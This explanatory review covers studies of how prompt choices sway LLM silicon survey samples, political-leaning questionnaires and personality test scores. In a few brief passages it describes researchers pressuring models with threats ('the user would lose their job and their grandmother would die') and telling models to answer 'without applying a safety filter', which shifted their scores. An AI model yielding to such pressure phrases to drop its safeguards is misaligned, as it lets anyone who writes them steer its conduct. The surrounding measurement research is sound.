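Cummins (2025) notes in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that companies including Ipsos and Qualtrics now market synthetic respondents. Cummins examined how far a sample of such respondents, called a silicon sample, depends on the way a researcher sets it up. The first of two studies used data from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measures belief in a just world, using six statements about whether people generally get what they deserve. The other asks for gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans and takes the difference. Among the 85 people, the two scores had a correlation of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45).

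Cummins simulated all 85 people under every combination of four choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 |
| Temperature or reasoning effort | Four temperatures for five of the models, two levels of effort for the other four |
| Personal details in the prompt | None, age and gender only, or extensive |
| Presentation | All items at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one item at a time |

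That makes (5 × 4 + 4 × 2) × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations, of which 232 gave a usable correlation. The correlations ran from −0.40 to 0.78 and averaged 0.21.

Small changes shifted the estimate considerably. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 0.24, the closest match to the human figure, at a temperature of 1 with extensive details and one item at a time. Changing only the temperature gave −0.18 at 1.5, 0.00 at 0.5 and 0.17 at 0.

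The average of 0.21 is only weak evidence that researchers should run many configurations and pool the results. It comes from one pair of questionnaires, and the human figure is so uncertain that any average between 0.05 and 0.45 would have been compatible with it.

That uncertainty also makes the silicon samples' errors look less serious. Cummins split the 85 people at random into two halves, 1,000 times over, and the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of 0.24. The silicon samples had a median error of 0.26, so a typical one predicted the correlation almost as well as 42 real people did. In an average split, 45% of configurations did better than the human half. However, 42 people are too few to estimate a correlation of this size well, so this is an easy standard to meet.

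Chance also explains some of the spread between configurations. By the usual formula, a correlation near 0.2 among 85 respondents has a standard error of about 0.10, and 232 estimates of it would typically run from about −0.1 to 0.5. The human halves differed by more than that formula predicts (it implies a median difference of about 0.14). If the silicon samples were equally noisy, chance alone could produce a range of roughly −0.3 to 0.7. The 31 usable configurations with a temperature of zero are better evidence that the configurations matter, because a model at that temperature gives nearly the same answer every time. Their correlations covered the same range, from −0.40 to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.37, and rerunning them would change little.

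The most successful configuration beat the human half in 89% of its splits. It used GPT-5 nano, presented one questionnaire at a time and gave no personal details. When the model receives the two questionnaires in separate requests without any personal details, nothing connects a simulated person's two scores, so any correlation between them is accidental. Of the 252 configurations, 56 have this defect. The check for incompatible options that Short and colleagues recommend would have removed them, and the range of results from the remaining configurations would better reflect what a careful researcher might find.

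Cummins also tested whether each configuration put simulated people in the same order as the real people they stood for, and whether it produced the right distribution of scores. No configuration ranked people well. The highest rank correlations were 0.40 for belief in a just world and 0.22 for gut feelings. For belief in a just world, simulated scores would have to move by an average of 19% of the scale's length to match the human distribution, compared with 5% for one half of the human data against the other. Configurations that ranked people better on the just-world questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation, so there was no good all-round setting to recommend.

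### Rerunning a published result

In the second study, Cummins revisited the mock interviews of Argyle and colleagues, using 500 of the ANES respondents. The 66 configurations combined four newer models with several temperatures or levels of effort, three styles of prompt (the original interview, a narrative profile and a list of bullet points) and two amounts of information. The model received either all the person's other answers or a reduced set that left out party, ideology, vote and feelings about the flag.

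For each configuration, Cummins correlated the simulated associations between questions with the human ones. The correlation was 0.72 for the original GPT-3 sample and ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 for the reruns, with a median of 0.58. The reruns' figures cover only 53 of the 66 configurations, because in the others the models refused to guess people's gender, age or race. Leaving out those three questions allowed all 66 to be included and widened the range to 0.01 to 0.86. Some of the 53 had very few complete respondents, in one case six, but among those with at least 100 the range was still 0.23 to 0.78.

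This does not show that Argyle and colleagues picked a flattering prompt. Their result is above the median but well short of the best, and GPT-3 was not among the four models, so every rerun also changed the model. They could also object to the reduced profile, since predicting someone's views without knowing their party is a different and harder task. Yet five of the ten best configurations used the reduced profile. The ranking also depends on the measure. The original sample had a smaller average gap between simulated and human associations (0.05) than any of the reruns (0.08 to 0.19), including those that beat it on the correlation.

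The reruns undermine any general claim that language models reproduce the structure of American opinion. A researcher also cannot assume that a setting that worked in one study will work in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full information and a temperature of 1.5 ranked first in the second study, but in the first it was only at the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation.

Cummins chose the configuration using half of the human data and tested it on the other half. This worked reasonably well in the interview study, where agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.80, but it failed with the two questionnaires. There, the chosen configuration gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, where the human correlation was 0.165, and −0.02 in the second, where the human correlation was 0.357. With about 42 people in each half, the chosen configuration had matched the first half mostly by chance. A researcher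 who collects enough human answers to choose a configuration reliably may have little need for simulated ones.

Other work suggests that Cummins's lists of choices were, if anything, too short. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a model to choose from a fixed list of answers, using 32 million simulated responses to four surveys of political attitudes. The method significantly affected how well the responses matched human data, for both individuals and subgroups. Restricting the model's output to the permitted answers worked best overall, while letting it reason first gave no consistent improvement. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and reported severe sensitivity to prompt wording.

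### The partisan gap in 600 specifications

Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, reached a more encouraging result with a similar method. They varied the model, persona, question framing, system message register, temperature and number of worked examples. The full grid had 2,592 cells. They ran 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 ANES and looked at the gap between simulated Democrats and simulated Republicans.

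The gap was in the same direction in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and in 83% for the third. All three figures are well above the threshold for a real signal, which a permutation test put at about 49%.

The choice that mattered most depended on the topic. On gun control, question framing explained 16% of the variance (an eta-squared of 0.160), and the model, the next largest factor, explained 6.5%. On the other two topics, the model explained the most. A researcher who focused mainly on the model because of those two topics would have overlooked the most influential choice on gun control. The separate effects of the six choices on gun control add up to at most about 48% of the variance, since no choice besides framing explains more than 6.5%. The rest must come from combinations of choices or from chance.

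The direction of the gap held up much better than its size. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, simulated Democrats and Republicans were 1.71 to 2.17 times as far apart as real ones.

A likely reason is that models answer as if the group label determined the response. Suppose 70% of one party and 30% of the other support a policy, a gap of 40 points. A model that always gives the majority view of the party named in the prompt will produce a gap of 100 points. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested for this by comparing how much of the variation in answers a demographic trait explains among simulated and real respondents. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, traits explained more of the variation among simulated respondents than among real ones in all 32 pairings of question and trait from the World Values Survey, and in 10 of 12 from the US General Social Survey.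 The exaggerated associations that Argyle and colleagues found near a temperature of zero fit this explanation, because at that setting a model nearly always gives its most probable answer.

Simulated respondents can exaggerate treatment effects as well as party differences. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2026 *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. It was often good at ranking the treatments, but its estimated effects were about twice the real ones. A researcher who uses a simulation to plan a study and expects twice the true effect will recruit a quarter of the participants required, because the number needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size.

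### A large gap and a small correlation

The two specification curves look contradictory mainly because the studies tested different properties of different kinds of effect. Crainic and colleagues took a contrast that is well known to be large and was named in the prompt, and tested whether its sign stayed the same. Cummins took a weak relationship between two attitudes, neither of which was revealed in the prompt, and measured how closely each configuration reproduced its size.

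The partisan gap may vary a good deal across specifications. If gaps are normally distributed and 95% of them are positive, their standard deviation is about 0.61 times their mean. A gap averaging 40 points would then have a standard deviation of 24, and a third of specifications would put it below 16 or above 64. For the question with 83% consistency, the standard deviation would be slightly larger than the mean. If the average gap were 5 points and the standard deviation were still 24, only 58% of specifications would show a positive gap.

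Cummins's correlations look more consistent when judged only by whether they are positive or negative. The correlations from the 31 configurations with a temperature of zero have a standard deviation of 0.37. If they are roughly normal and average 0.21, as the whole set does, about 71% of them are positive. That is a weak result, but it sounds far better than a range of −0.40 to 0.78.

Under almost any reasonable prompt, a simulated survey will probably show correctly which party supports gun control more, but few researchers need a simulation to find that out. They are more likely to want one to estimate a modest effect that nobody has measured yet, and in that case the choice of prompt can change even the sign of the estimate.

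## Political leanings

Researchers sometimes ask language models to answer political questions as a described Democrat or Republican. They have also asked political questions without describing anyone, to find out whether the models have a leaning of their own. They usually find that chat models lean left on economic questions and libertarian on social ones. Much of the evidence comes from the Political Compass Test, a public online questionnaire.

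The test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts their answers into a position on two scales from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

The scoring formula is not public. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and comparing the scores. They found that 18 statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, and the social score by 0.47.

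Some respondents tend to agree, or disagree, regardless of a statement's content. This tendency cancels out on the economic scale, where agreement counts as left-wing for nine statements and right-wing for the other nine. On the social scale the split is 31 to 12, so a model that gave the same extreme answer to every statement would score more than 4 points from the centre.

### Removing the forced choice

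By February 2024, 12 papers had reported giving the Political Compass Test to a language model. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that ten of these papers used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. When they gave the test to ten models without such an instruction, four models never picked an option, and the most compliant model picked one for 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies where the model picked no option, 95 stressed that it could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

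Röttger and colleagues then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Two versions of GPT-4 almost never chose an answer. The Llama 2 models chose one when plainly instructed to, but mostly stopped doing so when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. So whether a model gets a score at all depends on how the researcher presses it to answer.

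They also tried ten wordings of the opening question on the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map every time, but their positions moved by about 3 points. Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic scale and −5.2 on the social scale when asked for its "perspective", and −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the statement. The test's website had placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump closer together than those two positions in 2020. Changing the wording switched Mistral's answer between agreement and disagreement on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5's on 23.

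Finally, they asked the two models to argue for or against each statement in free text, for example in a blog post. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in free text, and neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

Röttger and colleagues describe the free-text answers as more right-wing and more libertarian. The evidence for the shift to the right is thin, since their percentages correspond to 4 of 6 economic statements for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral. The libertarian shift is clearer, at 11 of 13 social statements for GPT-3.5 and 9 of 13 for Mistral. But the models may have been more likely to disagree with any statement, because every reversal went from agreement to disagreement and the social statements are unbalanced.

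Changing the prompt can change a model's answer to one statement, its position on the map, or which side of the centre it falls on. These two models stayed on the same side of the centre, but their positions and many of their answers changed. Later studies have tested for all three kinds of change with more models and prompts.

### Individual answers

Small models can reverse an answer when the wording changes slightly. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama 3.1 model whether it agreed that "innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures". The model answered no, but it answered yes when they replaced "innocent individuals" with people who had not committed any crime, and "fear" with being anxious.

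Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) tested stability on a much larger set of questions in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They asked models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions, showing only the part of each motion that proposes action. For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, they repeated the vote with five variations of the prompt. One added detail, three replaced "for" and "against" with other pairs such as "support" and "oppose", and one reversed the order of the two options.

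Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Llama 2 7B changed their vote on a noticeable share of motions, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. But GPT-3.5 reversed its answers to 37% of the Political Compass statements. A model can therefore look consistent on one task and inconsistent on another, perhaps because a motion proposes something specific while many of the test's statements are slogans.

Larger models seem to give more reliable answers. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron et al., 2024) found that reliability increased as models grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Most of the models in this literature are small or have since been replaced, so their reversal rates are probably higher than those of current leading models.

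### The position on the map

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examined what changes a model's coordinates on the test. It tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the ten prompt wordings from Röttger and colleagues and two values for each of three settings that govern how a model picks its words, including temperature. Only one of the settings had a significant effect, and only in one model. The wording had a strong effect on the economic scores, but its effect on the social scores was not significant in every model.

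They also fine-tuned (further trained) each model on eight sets of text, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks. Across the 2,693 completed tests, including those of the original models, the wording significantly affected both scores in every model. Political text significantly shifted a score in 24 of 32 comparisons, and neutral text did so in 26. If the test measured political views as intended, political text should have had the larger effect.

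Their tests show that scores shifted, but not that the shifts were large. The comparisons also count runs of the same prompt as separate evidence, although those runs differ only in settings that have little effect. This makes small shifts look statistically significant. The problem affects neutral and political text equally, so it does not explain why neutral text shifted scores as much as political text did.

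Debevc and colleagues measured the shifts in points. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 300 configurations that varied the language (14 languages), the phrasing, the option labels and the order of the options. They calculated the expected score from the probability the model assigned to each option. In a separate English-only experiment, the models wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option.

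| Change | Shift in position (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the opening question | About 3 between the two furthest of ten wordings | Röttger and colleagues |
| Language | Often 0.5 to 0.8 | Debevc and colleagues |
| Writing an answer before choosing | 0.65 to the left and 0.72 towards libertarian, both compatible with no shift | Debevc and colleagues |
| The same, with the model's reasoning mode on | 1.91 to the left and 1.54 towards libertarian | Debevc and colleagues |
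| Telling the model to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter" | 0.59 to 3.12 towards authoritarian, depending on the model | Debevc and colleagues |
| Marxist or laissez-faire persona (Gemma 3 12B) | 14.4 between the two on the economic scale | Debevc and colleagues |

The comparisons between writing first and choosing directly use only 12 matching prompts per model. A persona also differs from a paraphrase because it instructs the model to take a side. The other shifts are large enough to matter, because Gemma 3 12B averaged only −2.73 on the economic scale without a persona.

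Debevc and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero can make results look steadier than they are. At low temperatures a model's uncertainty no longer appears as variation between repeated answers, but small changes to the prompt have more effect.

The choice of questionnaire also affects how models rank. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that the Political Compass has little documentation and includes statements with no obvious political content, such as one about astrology. They compared it with 27 items from established values surveys. The two questionnaires put roughly one pair of models in five in a different order on cultural questions (Kendall's rank correlation τ = 0.6) and one pair in seven on economic questions (τ = 0.71).

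GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, but also with a survey statement that government should do more to ensure everyone is provided for. A researcher who included only the first statement would record the model as right-wing, and one who included only the second would record it as left-wing.

### The side of the centre

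Faulborn and colleagues designed their measure so that a habit of agreeing could not produce a leaning. They used each statement in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version expressing the opposite view, and combined these with ten ways of asking for a response. Eleven models produced 88,110 answers, nearly all in free text, which a trained classifier labelled. For the statements on each side, let B be the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. The score is then

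(B for right-wing statements − B for left-wing statements) / 2,

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, so that B is 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, B is −0.2 and the score is −0.35. A model that agrees with everything scores zero.

Models trained to follow instructions, which include all chat models, scored left of centre however the researchers phrased the prompt, although GPT-4 was close to the centre. Base models, which have not had that training, shifted between left and right depending on the prompt. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored as moderately left-wing when the researchers asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when they used the words "please respond". Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier's confidence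 was too low, so the scores cover only the clearer answers.

Debevc and colleagues also found that the larger models leaned left and libertarian on average over their 300 configurations. In Gemma 3 27B, the largest of that family, 71% of economic answers were left-leaning and 70% of social answers were libertarian, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The smallest Gemma model landed near the centre of the map, and its answers pointed each way equally often. But it was hardly responding to the content of the statements, so its position doesn't indicate moderate views.

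In the parliamentary study, the models' votes agreed most with those of left-wing and green parties and least with those of right-wing conservative and far-right parties in all three countries. Chen and colleagues report that this pattern barely changed across the reworded prompts, even in models that changed their votes on individual motions. When the researchers named a party as the source of each motion, most models became less likely to support motions attributed to the right.

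Agreement with parties is an imperfect measure of political leanings. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to answer yes. A model that votes for most motions will agree most with whichever parties do the same. Chen and colleagues did not test reversed versions of the motions.

Their results also support the label "left" better than "libertarian". They used the parties' votes to place the models on scales from an expert survey of European parties. On Dutch motions, the models scored between 5 and 6 on the cultural scale, near moderate and mildly traditional parties, while the progressive parties scored between 1 and 2. Inconsistent voting could also have pulled the models' scores towards the middle.

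Studies using other methods mostly find a left-wing leaning too. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German voting-advice questionnaire and found that alignment with left-leaning parties was strongest in larger models. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios. Three models scored the replies from −100 (right) to +100 (left). These scorers came from the Claude, GPT and Grok families, which were also being tested. Seven of the eight tested models averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, which was not distinguishable from zero. The scorers gave a deliberately balanced reply 15.5, so part of the apparent leaning comes from the scoring, though all seven averages are higher than that.

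An overall leaning can also hide differences between topics. Ceron et al. found that larger models took left-wing positions on the environment and welfare, took right-wing positions on law and order, and showed no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy.

### Averaging over prompts and writing for users

Defenders of these tests can accept that single answers are unreliable, since errors tend to cancel out when researchers average over many items and prompts. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on similar grounds, citing work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires.

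The results from Röttger and colleagues support this defence better than their title suggests. A model's position varied by about 3 points across the ten wordings, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 1 point and a standard error of about 0.3 for the average. Mistral's scores were several points from the centre, well beyond that error. Random positions would also have fallen outside the left-libertarian quarter at least once in 20 tries, but neither model's did.

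However, averaging removes only the effects that differ between prompts. All ten wordings required the model to choose an option and warned that the user would otherwise lose their job. If those instructions bias the model's answers in one direction, adding more paraphrases will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Haller and colleagues tried to make the model's answers more consistent by adding context. They showed the model 60 answers from an elected Swiss politician, asked it to predict that person's next answer, and repeated this for up to 192 politicians. The predictions varied less across 50 paraphrases of each question than answers given without context did. With this context, however, they measured bias as the gap between the predicted and actual share of politicians answering yes. The method therefore measures how accurately a model simulates Swiss politicians,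 not how it answers when the prompt describes nobody.

The strongest objection to forced-choice tests is that users rarely ask a model to fill in a questionnaire, but instead ask it to write things. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. They ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models and classified each text's stance on the issue as for, against or neutral.

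When the request was phrased neutrally, each model took one stance in at least half of its texts on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 issues. It was mostly favourable or mostly critical on 111 of these and neutral or balanced on the other 69. Up to 25 of the 111 concern crimes or hateful ideologies, where most people would want a consistently critical stance. On 20 issues for which the researchers had US opinion data, all eight models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters.

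More realistic prompts therefore give results in the same general direction as the questionnaires, but the questionnaire score still doesn't describe well what users receive. A model that must agree or disagree on a test may write a balanced essay on the same issue. Users also reveal their own politics. *Framing the Narrative* describes a study in Brazil in which many models moved towards the left-wing or right-wing ideology that the user had declared, which an average over neutral requests would not show.

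Röttger and colleagues recommended in 2024 that researchers make local claims and test them with many prompts. By that standard, a researcher could report that GPT-4o mini usually writes favourably about a particular policy when users ask for essays. A claim that the model is left-wing would need evidence from many more kinds of use.

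## Personality test scores

Researchers give language models personality questionnaires much as they give them political ones. Most use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that each describes them. The researcher reverses the ratings of statements that indicate the opposite of a trait, so that a 2 for "tends to be quiet" counts as a 4 for extraversion, and then averages the ratings for each trait. The longer IPIP-NEO has 300 statements, 60 for each trait.

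Some researchers treat these scores as facts about the model that matter in practice. *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles* measures models' traits with mental health care in mind, and connects the traits to patients' trust. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* presents personality testing as relevant to AI safety and ethics. Both uses assume that a model would score much the same if someone else gave it the test.

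### One statement, sixteen prompts

Even for "is talkative", a researcher has to make several choices:

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rate your agreement with the statement | Rate how accurately the statement describes you |
| Order of options | From 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | From 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree) |
| Order of questions | After "is full of energy" | After "tends to be quiet" |
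| Persona | None | A Buddhist monk |

Two versions of each of the four choices give 16 prompts. If the score reflected a trait, the first three choices, unlike the persona, would hardly affect it. Question order matters only if the model sees the earlier questions and its answers, so it has no effect when researchers put each statement to the model in a fresh conversation, as many do.

### The case for stable traits

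*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) is the most thorough defence of these scores. Psychologists check a questionnaire by giving it to many people and seeing whether the answers form consistent patterns. One model with one prompt provides only one set of answers, so Serapio-García and colleagues turned each model into 1,250 simulated respondents by combining 50 short biographies, five opening phrases and five ways of presenting the rating scale. They gave the model each statement separately and recorded the rating it considered most probable.

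They then applied standard psychometric checks. Reliability concerns whether the answers to statements about the same trait go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score),

where k is the number of statements. If respondents who agree that they are talkative also agree that they are outgoing, the total score varies much more than the separate items would suggest, and α approaches 1. Serapio-García and colleagues required at least 0.70 on this and two similar measures.

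To test validity, they compared the IPIP-NEO with the BFI. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate at 0.60 or more on average. That correlation also had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40, since a questionnaire that measures five traits should distinguish them. They also checked whether the scores were related to measures of aggression, creativity, emotion and values as they are in people.

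| Model | α, lowest and highest trait | Correlation between questionnaires | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Required* | *0.70* | *0.60* | *0.40* |
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
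| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

All six base models failed. Of the 12 models trained to follow instructions, 11 were reliable and seven met every threshold in the table: three of the four Flan-PaLM models, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. (Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini fall just short on the last measure in another of the paper's tables.)

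The reliability threshold is easy to meet with so many statements. If the items have similar variances, a 60-item scale reaches an α of 0.70 when the average correlation between items is only 0.04, and 0.95 when it is 0.24. The agreement between the two questionnaires is harder to dismiss, although *FATE-5* (2026) notes that training data may include widely available questionnaire items.

Serapio-García and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict what a model writes. They added adjectives to the biographies to set a trait at one of nine levels, which for extraversion ranged from "extremely introverted" to "extremely extraverted". They then had four models write social media posts under the same descriptions and used separate software to rate the personality in the posts. Test scores and ratings had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.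 Much of this agreement must come from the adjectives, which influence both the answers and the posts. The experiment shows that a model can play a described character consistently across two tasks, but not that it has a character of its own without a description.

### Three prompts from three earlier studies

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, objected to using one model as a population. They compared it to calling a test reliable after one person took it repeatedly while pretending to be different people. They gave the IPIP-NEO to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models without biographies, using prompts from three published studies. One prompt offers lettered options, another numbered options, and the third asks for a score from 1 to 5. They also reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale for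 each prompt.

For ChatGPT, 29 of 30 comparisons between prompts showed a significant difference. For the Llama models the figure was between 19 and 26. The differences were often large, as the extraversion scores show:

| Prompt | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.57 | 4.23 | ChatGPT |
| Lettered, reversed | 4.02 | 4.17 | Llama 2 |
| Numbered options | 3.22 | 2.93 | ChatGPT |
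| Numbered, reversed | 3.72 | 3.31 | ChatGPT |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 2.47 | 4.09 | Llama 2 |
| Score from 1 to 5, reversed | 3.60 | 3.63 | Llama 2 |

Each model scores higher on extraversion than the other under three of the six prompts, though two of Llama's leads are tiny. Gupta and colleagues stress that researchers have no correct answer they can use to choose among the prompts.

ChatGPT's other scores suggest it barely responded to the content of the statements. It scored between 2.47 and 2.68 on all five traits when asked for a number from 1 to 5, and between 3.08 and 3.32 when given numbered options. Few respondents are equally extraverted, neurotic and conscientious, so these scores probably reflect a preference for certain positions on the scale. That preference would explain why all five scores moved together when the prompt changed. It can also affect answers to surveys of cultural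 values. The experiment is strong evidence against using those prompts with those models, but the prompts and models are now old.

### Reordered and reworded questions

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test called PERSIST. They gave 29 models the BFI and a 27-item questionnaire about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, though most of the comparisons used only 23 of the models. They shuffled the questions into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. They also varied the persona, whether the model reasoned before answering, and whether it could see the conversation so far. In most experiments they set the temperature to zero.

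Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each question's answers across runs. It fell as models grew, but was still above 0.3 in models with more than 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. The researchers suspect that part of the improvement in larger models is a ceiling effect, because these models' scores are more extreme and so have less room to vary.

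Several changes that might have steadied the answers did not do so consistently:

| Change | Effect on the variation in answers |
|---|---|
| Showing the conversation so far | Increased it in models below 50 billion parameters, reduced it in larger ones |
| Paraphrasing, compared with reordering | No clear difference in smaller models, more variation in larger ones |
| Reasoning before answering | Usually increased it |
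| Buddhist monk or teacher persona | Reduced it |
| Persona with schizophrenia | Increased it |
| Antisocial persona | No clear difference |
| Rewriting the statements to suit a language model | No clear difference |

The results for larger models come from only four models. A signed-rank test on four models cannot produce a p-value below 0.125, but the reported p-values are below 0.01, so the test presumably counted the questions as separate observations. The effect of reasoning is also hard to interpret because Tosato and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for that comparison, and a model that writes out its reasoning makes many more random word choices before it answers.

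### How both can be right

Serapio-García and colleagues gave their models one statement at a time, so they could not have found an effect of question order. Tosato and colleagues report that shuffling the questions makes a difference only when the model's earlier answers are in its context. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other on this point.

They also measured different things. Suppose a researcher gives two models four statements about extraversion in one conversation. Model X gives the same answers in any order. Model Y tends to stay consistent with its first answer, so starting with "is talkative" makes it appear more outgoing than starting with "tends to be quiet". The table shows the ratings after reversing the last two statements:

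| Statement | Model X, either order | Model Y, "is talkative" first | Model Y, "tends to be quiet" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is talkative | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Is full of energy | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Is reserved (reversed) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Tends to be quiet (reversed) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Extraversion** | **3.75** | **4.25** | **3.25** |

Model Y scores higher than model X on extraversion in the first order and lower in the second, although no answer changes by more than one point.

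Suppose the researcher gives model Y 50 biographies, and the second order lowers every rating by one point. Subtracting a constant does not change any variance, so α is the same in both orders. It could be 0.95 in both even though the scores differ by a quarter of the scale's range. Pooling the two orders would usually raise α, because the change of order moves all four ratings together, just as a real difference between respondents would. A high α shows that the answers within a set of prompts are consistent with one another, but the researcher has to compare the average scores from different prompts to find out whether the score depends on the prompt.

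As with political questionnaires, the overall score can be stable even when answers to single statements are not. The BFI has eight statements about extraversion. If the answer to each has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the answers vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√8, or about 0.11. If the answers all move together, as in model Y, the standard deviation of the average is still 0.3. Tosato and colleagues emphasise variation in single questions, which could occur in either case.

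Whether the prompts include personas explains more of the disagreement. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested 11 models in two sessions to see whether differences in a model's openness score between settings would recur. When only the temperature, random seed and system message varied, the correlation between the two sessions was about zero, so the differences were noise around the model's average. With personas, openness scores varied about twice as much and the differences were far more reproducible, although reproducibility barely improved for conscientiousness. Serapio-García and colleagues included a biography in every prompt, so there were real differences for their questionnaires to measure, while Gupta and colleagues used no biographies.

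### Newer models and actual behaviour

More recent studies still find prompt sensitivity, but its size varies by model and by method of measurement. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning and response options. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini changed relatively little, but those of other models changed more, sometimes more in one language than another. The researchers used the two prompts at different times, so model updates may explain some of the change. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, of the methods it compared, questionnaires were the most sensitive to the prompt and a measure based on a model's internal activations was the least sensitive.

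The general profile seems to vary less with the prompt than the ranking of models does. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models score higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the darker traits. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures*, models likewise scored above people on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. But these answers make a respondent look good, and a model trained to be a pleasant assistant might give them however it behaves. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models both questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

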